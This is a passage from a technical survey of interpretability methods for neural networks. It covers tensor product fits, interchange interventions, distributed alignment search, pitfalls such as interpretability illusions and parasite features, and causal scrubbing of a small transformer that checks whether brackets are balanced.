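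The tree-based encoders captured some structure. Vectors fitted with tree positions were noticeably closer to the sentiment model's than vectors fitted with a bag of words, though this didn't help the classifier. All four encoders also did worst on analogies between sentences that should hold only if word order makes no difference. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the encodings are bags of words with incomplete structural information added.

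The tree therefore fixes the order in which a recursive network combines its inputs, but training determines how much of the tree's structure the resulting vectors retain. If the words alone are usually enough to predict a review's sentiment, for example, the composition function can do little more than add the word vectors. Showing that the vectors encode the tree requires testing them, preferably on a task that depends on structure.

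### Learning the roles

The decomposition network can only test role schemes that a researcher specifies. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network to learn the roles. This role learner, ROLE, runs an LSTM over the input and assigns each symbol a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors. A penalty during training pushes each mixture towards a single role.

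They applied the role learner to a GRU trained on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump left after walk twice" that the network must translate into a series of actions. The GRU was 98.5 percent accurate. None of the hand-made role schemes came close to explaining its encodings. The best, the neighbour scheme, had a substitution accuracy of 44.0 percent, while tree positions had 4.3 percent. The learned roles reached 94.8 percent, or 92.4 percent when the researchers allowed only one role per word and refitted the vectors. A poor fit may therefore mean only that nobody tried the right scheme, not that the encodings lack symbolic structure. This could also be true of the bidirectional digit network.

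Learned roles have no labels, so Soulos and colleagues studied which words received which role and wrote out the rule as an ordinary algorithm. One role occurs only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Most of the others mark positions within a subcommand. The algorithm predicted every word's role correctly in 98.7 percent of test commands. Writing out the rule makes it possible to see how much the roles contribute, which is important because an LSTM is flexible enough to do some of the computation itself, much as a powerful probe can.

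The researchers also edited the encodings. When they subtracted the term for "opposite" from the encoding of "jump opposite left" and added the term for "around" in the same role, the decoder produced the actions for "jump around left". Even long series of such edits usually gave the predicted output, which indicates that the decoder uses these terms. When they applied the role learner to the four sentence encoders, it still found little evidence of compositional structure.

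### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the steps

The arithmetic language illustrates what these equations leave out. Suppose a network's final encoding is just the value of the expression. Roles based on tree position would fit it badly, because the 2 is in the same position in (5 - (2 + 3)) and (5 + (2 + 3)) but lowers the value of the first and raises the value of the second. A scheme with only two roles, positive and negative, would fit perfectly if each numeral's filler vector were the number itself and the role vectors were 1 and -1. The sum for (5 - (2 + 3)) would then be 5 × 1 + 2 × (-1) + 3 × (-1) = 0.

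This equation fits whether the network follows the recursive or the cumulative strategy, because both end with the same value. It also does not show how the network handles the brackets. Whoever assigns the roles has to work out which numerals are negative, and that is the difficult part of the task. Soulos and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unknown how a network's weights turn its input into a tensor product representation.

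They proposed studying partial inputs, such as "jump right" before the word "twice" arrives. In arithmetic, this would distinguish the recursive strategy from the cumulative one. After the 7 in (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)), a recursive encoding must store 8 separately from the inner bracket's result, -2, along with the operators still to be applied. A cumulative encoding needs only the running total, 10, and the signs for the brackets that are still open. Fitting an equation after every symbol would show how the encoding changes, but it wouldn't explain how the weights produce those changes.

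### Testing the composition function directly

Tensor product fits ask whether the parts and their positions are present in the vector for the whole. But a tree network can be compositional without keeping the parts. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a measure closer to the definition of compositionality, called tree reconstruction error. The investigator chooses a composition function, written ∗, and a distance δ. Each basic symbol gets a vector, and larger expressions get theirs by composition:

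f̂(whole) = f̂(left) ∗ f̂(right)

An optimiser then adjusts the symbol vectors to bring f̂(x) as close as possible to the network's vector f(x). The error is the average of δ(f(x), f̂(x)) over the dataset, and it is zero exactly when the network's vectors obey the chosen composition rule on every input.

The choice of ∗ largely determines what the result means. Andreas showed that if every input has its own tree and ∗ can be any function, some function always gives an error of zero, since it can look up the right answer. For a tree network, using the network's own composition function as ∗ (with three inputs in the arithmetic case) also gives an error of zero, and we learn nothing from it. The measure is informative only when ∗ is simpler than the network, such as addition or a single linear map.

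A small reconstruction error can also hide a complete failure to represent order. In the hand-built arithmetic network described earlier, (5 - 2) has a vector of about (1, 0.03) and (2 - 5) has one of about (1, -0.03). Addition gives both expressions the same vector because they have the same parts, and the best single vector for the pair is (1, 0). The cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, is less than 0.0005 in each case. But (1, 0) reads out as 0, and the correct values are 3 and -3. A substitution test would expose this failure immediately.

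A low error can also mean that the vectors encode very little. Andreas used addition and cosine distance to track networks as they learned visual concepts such as "green with heavy stroke". The error was low at the start, when the vectors hardly distinguished between inputs, then rose before falling again. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the measure to phrases in language models. It fits a function to predict a phrase's vector from the model's own vectors for its two parts, instead of fitting new vectors for the words.

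### Transformers and language models

Much of the newer work applies tensor products to transformers. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. They treated the board's 64 squares as roles and the contents of a square (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's) as fillers. Their probe read the board with 99 percent accuracy, which matched separate linear probes for each square, and used 57.5 percent as many parameters. This suggests that the directions for different squares share structure. Editing the board through the probe changed the predicted legal moves almost exactly as the rules require, though they tried a range of edit strengths on each test case.

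McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, returned to the original method under the name DISCOVER. They trained GRUs, transformers and simple feedforward networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, and repeated each combination of network and task ten times. Bidirectional roles gave an average substitution accuracy of at least 0.973 in every combination. The neighbour scheme always did worse, even though it had 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so the number of adjustable parameters alone doesn't explain the good fits.

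They then examined seven language models, taking the vector at the full stop as a summary of the sentence before it. Since the models have no separate decoder for this vector, the researchers trained one to reconstruct the sentence. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fit much better than roles based on the grammatical tree. These vectors seem to represent a sentence mainly as a sequence of words, even when it contains nested clauses.

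The new decoders often reconstructed complex sentences better from the fitted vectors than from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a sign that the models use a noisy version of the symbolic format, which the equation cleans up. Another contributing factor is that the equation receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore information that the model's own vector has partly lost. High substitution accuracy shows that the equation supplies everything the decoder needs, but the real encoding may contain less.

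Another experiment did not use the specially trained decoder. The researchers replaced GPT-OSS-20b's own vectors for the variable parts of the input, at every layer, with vectors from a fitted equation, and let the model answer as usual. They report that its behaviour changed little on tasks covering arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The arithmetic problems, such as 7 + -6 * 3, have two operations and no brackets, so they test the order of operations but not deeper nesting. The equation has a separate term for each symbol, so it can represent -6 and 3 but not, in general, their product. If the model still answers correctly, it must be able to multiply at later positions, using vectors that the researchers didn't replace. The intact model may start the multiplication earlier, though.

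## Swapping internal states to test what a stage does

An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the network's internal state from the source run into the base run, which then continues. The experimenter makes the matching swap in a symbolic model of the task and checks whether the model's output agrees with the network's. Swapping states in the network tests how it uses the information that a probe or fitted encoder finds in a hidden state.

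*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third. On (1, 2, 3) it answers 6. In a run on (4, 5, 6) the intermediate sum is 9, so copying that sum into the first run should change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12.

The same kind of swap can distinguish between two strategies for processing nested expressions. For example, the base could be (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)), which equals 12, and the source could be (1 + ((6 - 3) + 4)). The experimenter pauses the base run just after the 7, copies in internal state from the source run just after the 3, and then runs the network on the rest of the base.

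| What the experimenter copies | Value in the base | Value from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the inner bracket (recursive strategy) | -2 | 3 | 8 - (3 - 2) = 7 |
| Running total (cumulative strategy) | 10 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| The whole hidden state | Everything so far | Everything so far | (1 + ((6 - 3) - 2)) = 2 |

An answer of 7 would support the recursive strategy, and an answer of 6 would support the cumulative one. The last row doesn't distinguish between them, because both predict 2.

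### Causal abstraction and its score

These tests check for a general relation called causal abstraction. The symbolic model consists of variables and rules that compute each variable from others. An alignment assigns each variable a group of neurons and a function that reads the variable's value from that group. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. The symbolic model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the neurons and then reading off the variables always gives the same result as reading off the variables and then making the matching change in the symbolic model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. The alignment specifies those locations.

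Trained networks rarely match a symbolic model perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs for which N(b, s) = A(b, s)) / (all pairs tested)

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and A(b, s) is the symbolic model's output after the matching swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models.

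Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why a probe can't replace swapping internal states. For the input (i, j, k), the network's three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output copies the second unit. A probe would find i + j in the first unit with perfect accuracy. But copying that unit's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6, because the output doesn't depend on it.

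### When the test is empty

In a tree network, replacing the whole vector for (2 + 3) in (5 - (2 + 3)) with the one for (4 + 5) is the same as running the network on (5 - (4 + 5)), so a successful swap provides no new information. The whole-state swap in the table above has the same problem, because a GRU's later steps depend on the earlier symbols only through its hidden state.

The test becomes informative inside the composition function. In the hand-built arithmetic network, the horizontal coordinate holds the operands' sum and the vertical one their difference until the operator erases one of them. Suppose the experimenter copies one of these coordinates, before the operator's contribution, from a run on 9 and 4, whose sum is 13 and whose difference is 5. Ignoring small errors, the explanation predicts:

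| Base | Normal answer | After swapping the horizontal coordinate | After swapping the vertical coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 + 3) | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| (5 - 3) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The two unchanged answers are as informative as the two changed ones, because the swap would have affected them if the operator had erased a coordinate only partly. Running the same experiment on the trained network of Hupkes and colleagues would turn what their plots show into numerical predictions and test them.

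Swapping one coordinate of a finished vector needs more care. In the hand-built network, a bracket ending in an addition, such as (2 + 3), has a vector of about (0.05, 1), and (9 - 4) has a vector of about (1, 0.05). Copying the horizontal coordinate of the second into the first gives (1, 1), which reads as 100, although both brackets equal 5. The network never produces this vector on its own, so we learn little about its normal operation from this answer. Partial swaps should combine coordinates that could plausibly occur together, which here means taking them from brackets with the same final operator.

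Swapping internal states tests more in networks that aren't given a tree. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position at each layer, and information can reach the output by many routes. Swapping one vector may therefore not have the predicted effect, so it is worth reporting when it does.

### Natural-language inference in BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to natural-language inference, where a network decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Their dataset uses templates to generate sentences with nested quantifiers, negation and modifiers, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". The program that assigns the labels works up a tree, finding the relation between each pair of corresponding words, then combining these into relations between phrases and finally between the sentences.

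This program served as the symbolic model. As a simplified example, "some happy baker" contradicts "no baker" because every happy baker is a baker. If the experimenter copies in the reverse relation from another pair, so that the first phrase is the more general one, the symbolic model changes its label to neutral. This is the correct label for a pair like "some person" and "no baker", since there can be a person without there being a baker.

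The researchers trained two networks on a difficult split of the data. A BERT-based classifier reached 88.5 percent test accuracy, and a bidirectional LSTM reached 46.3 percent. A tree network designed for this dataset had reached 80.2 percent in earlier work, so BERT did better without being given the tree. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT had learned something like the tree anyway.

They tested thirteen nodes of the tree, one at a time. For each node, they tried dozens of locations in BERT's 12 layers. These were the vectors above the words that the node combines and above the special symbols that mark the start of the input and the sentence boundaries. At each location, they ran a million swaps, one for every ordered pair of 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions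 and at least one swap changed the symbolic model's answer.

| Relation in the symbolic model | Largest consistent set, BERT (%) | Largest consistent set, LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjectives | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Verbs | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Subject nouns | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The best match was the vector in BERT's fourth layer above the adjective in the first sentence's object. On 383 of the 1,000 examples, it behaved exactly like the relation between the two object noun phrases.

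These percentages aren't shares of successful swaps. A set of 383 examples contains about 147,000 ordered pairs, or 15 percent of the million. The overall success rate at that location could be much higher, because the criterion rejects an example if a single swap with another member of the set fails. The criterion is lenient in other ways, because the search picks the best location and set of examples after seeing the results, and a set qualifies even if only one of its swaps should change the answer.

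Geiger and colleagues also tested variants of the hypothesis that added words to the object noun phrases or removed them. All the variants fitted fewer examples, though some came close. The variant that added the subject noun of the first sentence, which does not belong in the object, still fitted 37.2 percent of examples. The variant that removed the first sentence's adjective fitted only 15.8 percent. The evidence that BERT uses this adjective here is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leaves out all other words.

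Probes trained on 12,800 examples detected the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location the researchers considered, and subtracting performance on a control task didn't change the pattern. Swaps succeeded at only a few locations. BERT apparently encodes the relation in many places but uses it in only a few of them, as in the example of the three-unit network.

### Learning which direction to swap

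The study of BERT swapped whole vectors. If a variable occupies only part of a vector, and that part doesn't coincide with particular neurons, neither whole vectors nor single neurons are the right thing to swap. In the hand-built arithmetic network, for example, a numeral's value depends on the total of its two coordinates, so 2 could be (0.40, 0.62) and 3 could be (0.70, 0.33). Copying only the first coordinate of 3 into 2 gives a total of 1.32, which represents 32, and copying only the second gives 0.73, which represents -27.

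The solution is to rotate the axes so that one of them runs along the diagonal, and then swap along that axis. In general, the new state is

h′ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s - h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source states. The k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one, and together they span the subspace to swap. With the single direction (1, 1)/√2, the 2 becomes (0.405, 0.625), which reads as 3. Everything perpendicular to the diagonal stays as it was.

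Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns R from the network's behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a symbolic model, a location in the network and the number of dimensions k for each variable.
2. For many pairs of inputs, calculate the symbolic model's output after a swap.
3. With the network's weights frozen, make the corresponding swap in the subspace that R spans, and adjust R by gradient descent until the network's outputs match.
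4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching (copying internal states between runs) in a transformed set of axes. Each variable gets one subspace, and a remaining subspace holds activity irrelevant to the behaviour. Choosing k normally takes a manual search, but Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many dimensions each variable needs along with the rotation.

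A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, in which the network receives four small vectors and determines whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). The hypothesis is that the network computes both equalities before comparing them. For the input A, A, B, C, the left equality is true and the right one is false, so the answer is "no". If the hypothesis is correct, replacing the internal state that represents the left equality with the corresponding state from an input where that equality is false should change the answer to "yes".

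*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found perfect alignments for this hypothesis and for a task about whether one word entails another. However, the entailment subspace consisted of smaller subspaces that encoded the two words' identities. Swapping both identities has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network computed the relation at that point. The equality subspace did not consist of such smaller subspaces. The same problem can arise in arithmetic, where a subspace that encoded 2 and 3 separately would pass a test for the value of (2 + 3).

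The layers where an alignment works well can also indicate the order in which a network carries out its steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the equality experiment on a three-layer network. Rotations matched the two equalities much less well in the third layer than in earlier layers, plausibly because the network had already combined them by then.

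### Different procedures for different inputs

A middling score is hard to interpret. If 70 percent of swaps succeed, the symbolic model might be right about most inputs, or it might misdescribe how the network handles all of them but still often predict the result of a swap. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by using different symbolic models for different inputs.

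They first trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. After training, it made no mistakes on the task. They then used DAS to look for seven quantities at each layer: each number, the sum of each pair, and the sum of all three. Each number had its own subspace up to layer 4, while only the complete sum had one at layer 11. Between these layers, no informative hypothesis fitted perfectly. Among the three pairs, the sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number when it processes the second.

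The complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the network hadn't added anything yet. This happens because, as with whole subtrees, copying everything that affects the answer from the source makes the network give the source's answer, whatever stage it has reached. Pîslar and colleagues call the complete sum the trivial model because it is always accurate but explains no intermediate step.

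The combined models assign each input either to an informative symbolic model or to the trivial one. A greedy algorithm first finds the largest group of inputs on which one of the models reaches a chosen accuracy, sets that group aside, and repeats the search on the rest. The explanation's strength is the share of inputs assigned to informative models, and its faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy.

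Strength trades off against faithfulness. An explanation that assigns every input to the trivial model is perfectly faithful but has zero strength. An explanation that applies one informative model to every input has a strength of 1, but will usually mispredict the results of some swaps. Combining models can improve this trade-off if the network represents different quantities on different inputs.

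The second experiment used Boolean expressions of the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). Each OP either negates its argument or leaves it unchanged, B is "and" or "or", and X and Y are true or false, which makes 64 inputs. The task can be solved by working outwards from the inner operators, or by first using De Morgan's laws to move an outer negation inwards, so that ¬(¬X ∧ Y) becomes X ∨ ¬Y. Pîslar and colleagues tested the variables of both procedures at layer 10.

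| Variables at layer 10 | Inputs explained at 100% faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Any one of these alone | At most about 50% |
| X on some inputs, OP₂(X) on others | 75% |
| OP₂ on some inputs, X after both operators on others | 88% |

The first combination suggests that the network has already applied the inner operator on some inputs but still holds X itself on others. The second contains a variable from the De Morgan procedure. Because 88 percent is only about 56 expressions, a few swaps could change the figures noticeably.

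When the required faithfulness fell to 80 percent, every model, alone or combined, covered all 64 inputs. Much of this is due to the task. If base and source range over all the inputs, swapping OP₂(X) brings in a different truth value only half the time, and in half of those cases the other side of the "and" or "or" makes the difference irrelevant. The right answer changes in only a quarter of swaps, so a subspace with no effect on the network would score 75 percent. In the addition task, such a subspace would score 6.7 percent when tested on the sum of the first two numbers. Scores from the two tasks aren't comparable unless researchers report this baseline or count only swaps that should change the answer.

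The combined models also do not explain why an input belongs to one group rather than another. The program sorts inputs by whether their swaps succeed, so the combined models are guaranteed, or at least very likely, to improve somewhat on a single model. A stronger explanation would include a rule that predicts the group of inputs not used in the sorting, for example that the network takes the De Morgan route when the outer operator is a negation. Resampling tests check a whole explanation with similar rigour by randomising everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct.

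### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. A variable could lie along a curve or in some more complicated arrangement, and a nonlinear map could straighten it out before the swap. Sutter and colleagues showed that allowing every such map makes the whole test meaningless. They proved that any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, at least for swaps between states that real inputs produce, under five assumptions:

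- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of symbols do.
- No two inputs have the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

The map works roughly like an enormous lookup table. Each input has its own hidden state, so a swapped state can contain enough information to identify both the base and the source. The map can then turn that state into one that produces the algorithm's answer, because every output is reachable. The network contributes little beyond a distinct hidden state for each input and a way to produce each output.

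The proof's assumptions are weak enough to be a concern for nested arithmetic. An ideal network that gave (2 + 3) and (1 + 4) the same vector would violate the second assumption, but a trained network usually leaves a tiny difference between the two vectors, which is enough to satisfy it.

Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps. On hierarchical equality, the decline in the third layer disappeared and both equalities seemed to be available throughout the network. Even a network with random weights reached more than 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task first works out the order in which the names occur. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to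 untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues give part of the reply themselves. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't occurred in training. On the hierarchical equality task, an algorithm that first copies x₁ stayed at about 50 percent with every map they tried, even though x₁ seems to be present in the hidden states. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a safeguard. For nested tasks, the natural choice is expressions deeper than those used to fit the map. Ordinary held-out examples are a weaker safeguard, since the maps in the main experiments generalised to them.

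Another reply is to keep the maps linear. On the names task, linear maps became more accurate as the model improved during training, while the most flexible maps were near-perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues found the linear account appealing for this reason but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

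The case for linear maps depends on the network. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. The same paper cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly nonlinear "onion" representations. The arithmetic GRU is much more like these networks than like a language model. A failed linear search and a successful nonlinear search are therefore both weak evidence about whether a small recursive network encodes a variable.

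The dilemma resembles the older argument about how powerful a probe should be, and some of the same remedies apply. Researchers can report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, and they can fit the same maps to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the accuracy comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. This comparison would have shown that the perfect scores on Pythia were misleading. It can't determine which algorithm a trained network follows when more than one beats the control. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* as evidence that many algorithms can align with a single network.

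### Directions that only appear to carry a variable

Linear maps can mislead as well. In 2024, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in subspace patching that requires two directions in the hidden state. The first varies with the variable of interest but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second is dormant, meaning that it stays at zero on ordinary inputs but would change the output if moved away from zero.

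For example, the two coordinates (c, d) might be (-1, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run. Swapping c alone doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore c. Swapping d alone doesn't either, because d is the same in both runs. But swapping the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 turns the base state (-1, 0) into (0, 1). The difference in c between the runs has now changed d, which changes the output. An experimenter who tested only the diagonal would conclude that it carries the variable, although the network never uses c and never activates d.

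Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reply as saying that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network ignores. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, which requires only that interventions have matching effects. A distributed variable may well have a component that later layers don't read, and including that component doesn't in itself make a swap misleading. The defence is less helpful for understanding how the network computes its answer on ordinary inputs, where the dormant direction plays no part.

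*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that can occur without a dormant direction. Suppose a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by tracking whether the subject is singular or plural, and also has a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A direction between this neuron and the one that controls the verb could make it look as if "the man" calls for "is" and "the woman" for "are". The model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, but the link from gender to the verb exists only in the alignment map.

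The paper reports finding such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. The extra flexibility matters because a rotation limits how large an effect an idle difference can cause. In the two-coordinate example, a swap along a single direction can shift d by at most half the gap in c. A general linear map can amplify the gap, so even a small idle difference can cause a large effect. With a rotation, this can still happen if the idle difference is large to begin with.

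One check is to split a learned direction into its parts and swap each part separately, as in the example above. If neither part has an effect alone, the apparent variable depends on the connection the map made between them. Small effects that build up gradually across several parts would be less suspicious, because a distributed variable can work that way.

The arithmetic GRU could easily produce a false result of this kind. Its hidden states contain some information about the recursive result, and if it keeps a running total, changing that total changes the answer. An alignment map could connect the two and make the GRU appear to follow the recursive strategy. Testing varied expressions makes this harder. In (8 + ((5 - 7) - 2)), raising the value of the inner bracket by 1 should raise the answer by 1, while in (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)) it should lower the answer by 1. If a single direction always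 changes the running total in the same way for a given change in the bracket's value, it can match only one of these expressions. Researchers should therefore run swaps on brackets after a plus and after a minus, and report the two scores separately.

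## Scoring a whole explanation and telling rivals apart

An interchange intervention usually tests one variable at a time, but a complete explanation describes what every important part of the network does and implies that the rest makes no difference. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced a way to test all of these claims together.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by making replacements that should not affect the network's performance if the explanation is correct. Suppose a component is thought to compute only whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. An experimenter can then replace its output on one string with its output on any other string that gives the same result, and the network should do just as well. The method also randomises everything that should be irrelevant. An interchange intervention, by contrast,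 usually brings in a different value rather than an equivalent one.

### The bracket checker

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The task is nested, and the proposed explanation runs all the way from the input to the answer. The network isn't recursive, though, since each of its three layers has its own weights and runs once. Each layer has two attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small feedforward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. The network outputs its answer at a start marker placed before the first bracket.

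To check a string by hand, we can read it from right to left, starting at depth 0, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. In a balanced string, the depth never goes below 0, and it ends at 0 because the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

| String | Depth, read from right to left | Equal counts | Never negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Pass | Pass |
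|)(() | 1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0 | Pass | Fail |
| )(() | 1, 0, -1, 0 | Pass | Fail |
|)) | 1, 2, 3, 2 | Fail | Pass |
| ((() | 1, 0, -1, -2 | Fail | Fail |

The network seems to use proportions instead of depths. At each position it computes p, the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string. The counts are equal if p is exactly 0.5 at the first bracket, and the depth never goes negative if p never exceeds 0.5. The explanation assigns the work as follows, with heads named by layer and number, both counted from 0:

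- Head 0.0 attends about equally to a position and everything after it. Opening and closing brackets make it write in almost exactly opposite directions, so the average encodes p.
- The MLPs in the first two layers turn p into pass or fail results.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the equal-counts test from the first bracket to the start marker.
- Head 2.1 looks for a negative depth at any position and reports it to the start marker.

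### One scrubbed run

The first version that Redwood Research tested made claims only about the last step: heads 1.0 and 2.0 report equal counts, head 2.1 reports whether the depth ever goes negative, and nothing else that feeds directly into the answer matters. A scrubbed run begins with a reference string, for example (()()), which passes both tests. The experimenter then takes these steps:

1. For head 1.0, pick a random string that also passes the equal-counts test, such as)((), run the network on it and keep the head's output.
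2. For head 2.0, do the same with a separately chosen string, such as )(().
3. For head 2.1, pick a string whose depth never goes negative, such as)).
4. For everything else that feeds the answer, use any string at all.
5. Combine these outputs at the start marker, let the network finish, and compute the loss against the label of the reference string.

The three strings chosen for the heads are all unbalanced, and the network never processes the reference string. If the explanation is right, it should nevertheless answer "balanced". (For an unbalanced reference string, the replacements have to match its result on each test, whether pass or fail.)

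Redwood Research used 2,000 such runs for each version of the explanation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is near 0 for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake. The score is

loss recovered = (L_random - L_scrubbed) / (L_random - L_intact)

where L_intact is the loss of the untouched network and L_random is the loss after shuffling its outputs among the strings.

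| What the explanation covers | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Outputs shuffled among strings | 4.30 | 0% |
| The two tests and their heads | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, with a check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| Also how heads 1.0 and 2.0 obtain their result from p | 0.53 | 88% |
| Instead, how head 2.1 obtains its result at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
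| Both of these details together | 1.22 | 72% |

More detailed explanations score lower because a more specific claim permits more replacements, each of which can go wrong. A detailed explanation that scores 72 percent may therefore be more informative than a vague one that scores 93 percent. The losses of the two detailed halves, 0.53 and 0.68, roughly add up to the combination's loss of 1.22.

Head 2.1 was the hardest part to explain. Scrubbing its input position by position requires drawing up to 40 strings independently, and one misleading signal among them can make the network output "unbalanced". The first attempt recovered only 77 percent. Redwood Research raised this to 84 percent by correcting p to account for the fact that head 0.0 attends slightly to earlier brackets.

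### Why 88 percent hid a missing feature

Besides comparing the counts, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an opening bracket, which the first version left out. This extra check affects which head detects the problem but never changes the correct answer. If a string has equal counts but starts with a closing bracket, its depth must be -1 just before the last step of the right-to-left reading, so it fails the other test anyway.

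In the run above, head 2.0 received the string `)(()`. The first version permits this because the counts are equal, but the real head treats the string as unbalanced and pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Adding the check on the first bracket rules out such replacements when the reference string is balanced. The loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced strings.

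Redwood Research acknowledged that the 88 percent score alone wouldn't have shown that the explanation needed improvement. The wrong feature and the right one are highly correlated, so most of the replacements were harmless. The remaining 12 percent could also have come from a neglected pathway or from heads that carry out the right test imprecisely. The clue came from plots of the heads' outputs, in which head 2.0 gave evidence against many strings with equal counts. These strings started with a closing bracket.

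The same plots show that the 93 percent version is incomplete too. On strings that fail only the never-negative test, head 2.0's output should not indicate imbalance, but it did on about half of them. There is some evidence that head 1.1, which the explanation treats as irrelevant, detects certain negative depths and passes the information to head 2.0.

Breaking the loss down by input type is therefore more informative than a single percentage. Comparing two runs that differ in only one replacement also helps, since any change in the loss must come from that replacement.

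### A constant predictor scores 87 percent

Loss recovered depends heavily on its zero point. Shuffling the outputs gives a loss of 4.30 because the network is extremely confident. About 39 percent of the shuffled answers are wrong, and each wrong answer has an average loss of about 11, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in 50,000 for the correct label.

A predictor that ignored the string completely would do far better. About 26 percent of the strings in the test data are balanced, so it could always give "balanced" a probability of 0.26. Its loss would be

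-0.26 ln 0.26 - 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57

which counts as 87 percent recovered by the formula above. The next table adds a second scale, on which this constant predictor scores zero.

| | Loss | Recovered, shuffled outputs as zero | Recovered, constant predictor as zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 0.57 | 87% | 0% | 74% |
| The two tests and their heads | 0.52 | 88% | 9% | 88% |
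| With the first-bracket check | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| Most detailed version | 1.22 | 72% | -113% | 82% |

The first-bracket check now looks like a major discovery instead of a minor refinement, and the most detailed version looks worse than useless.

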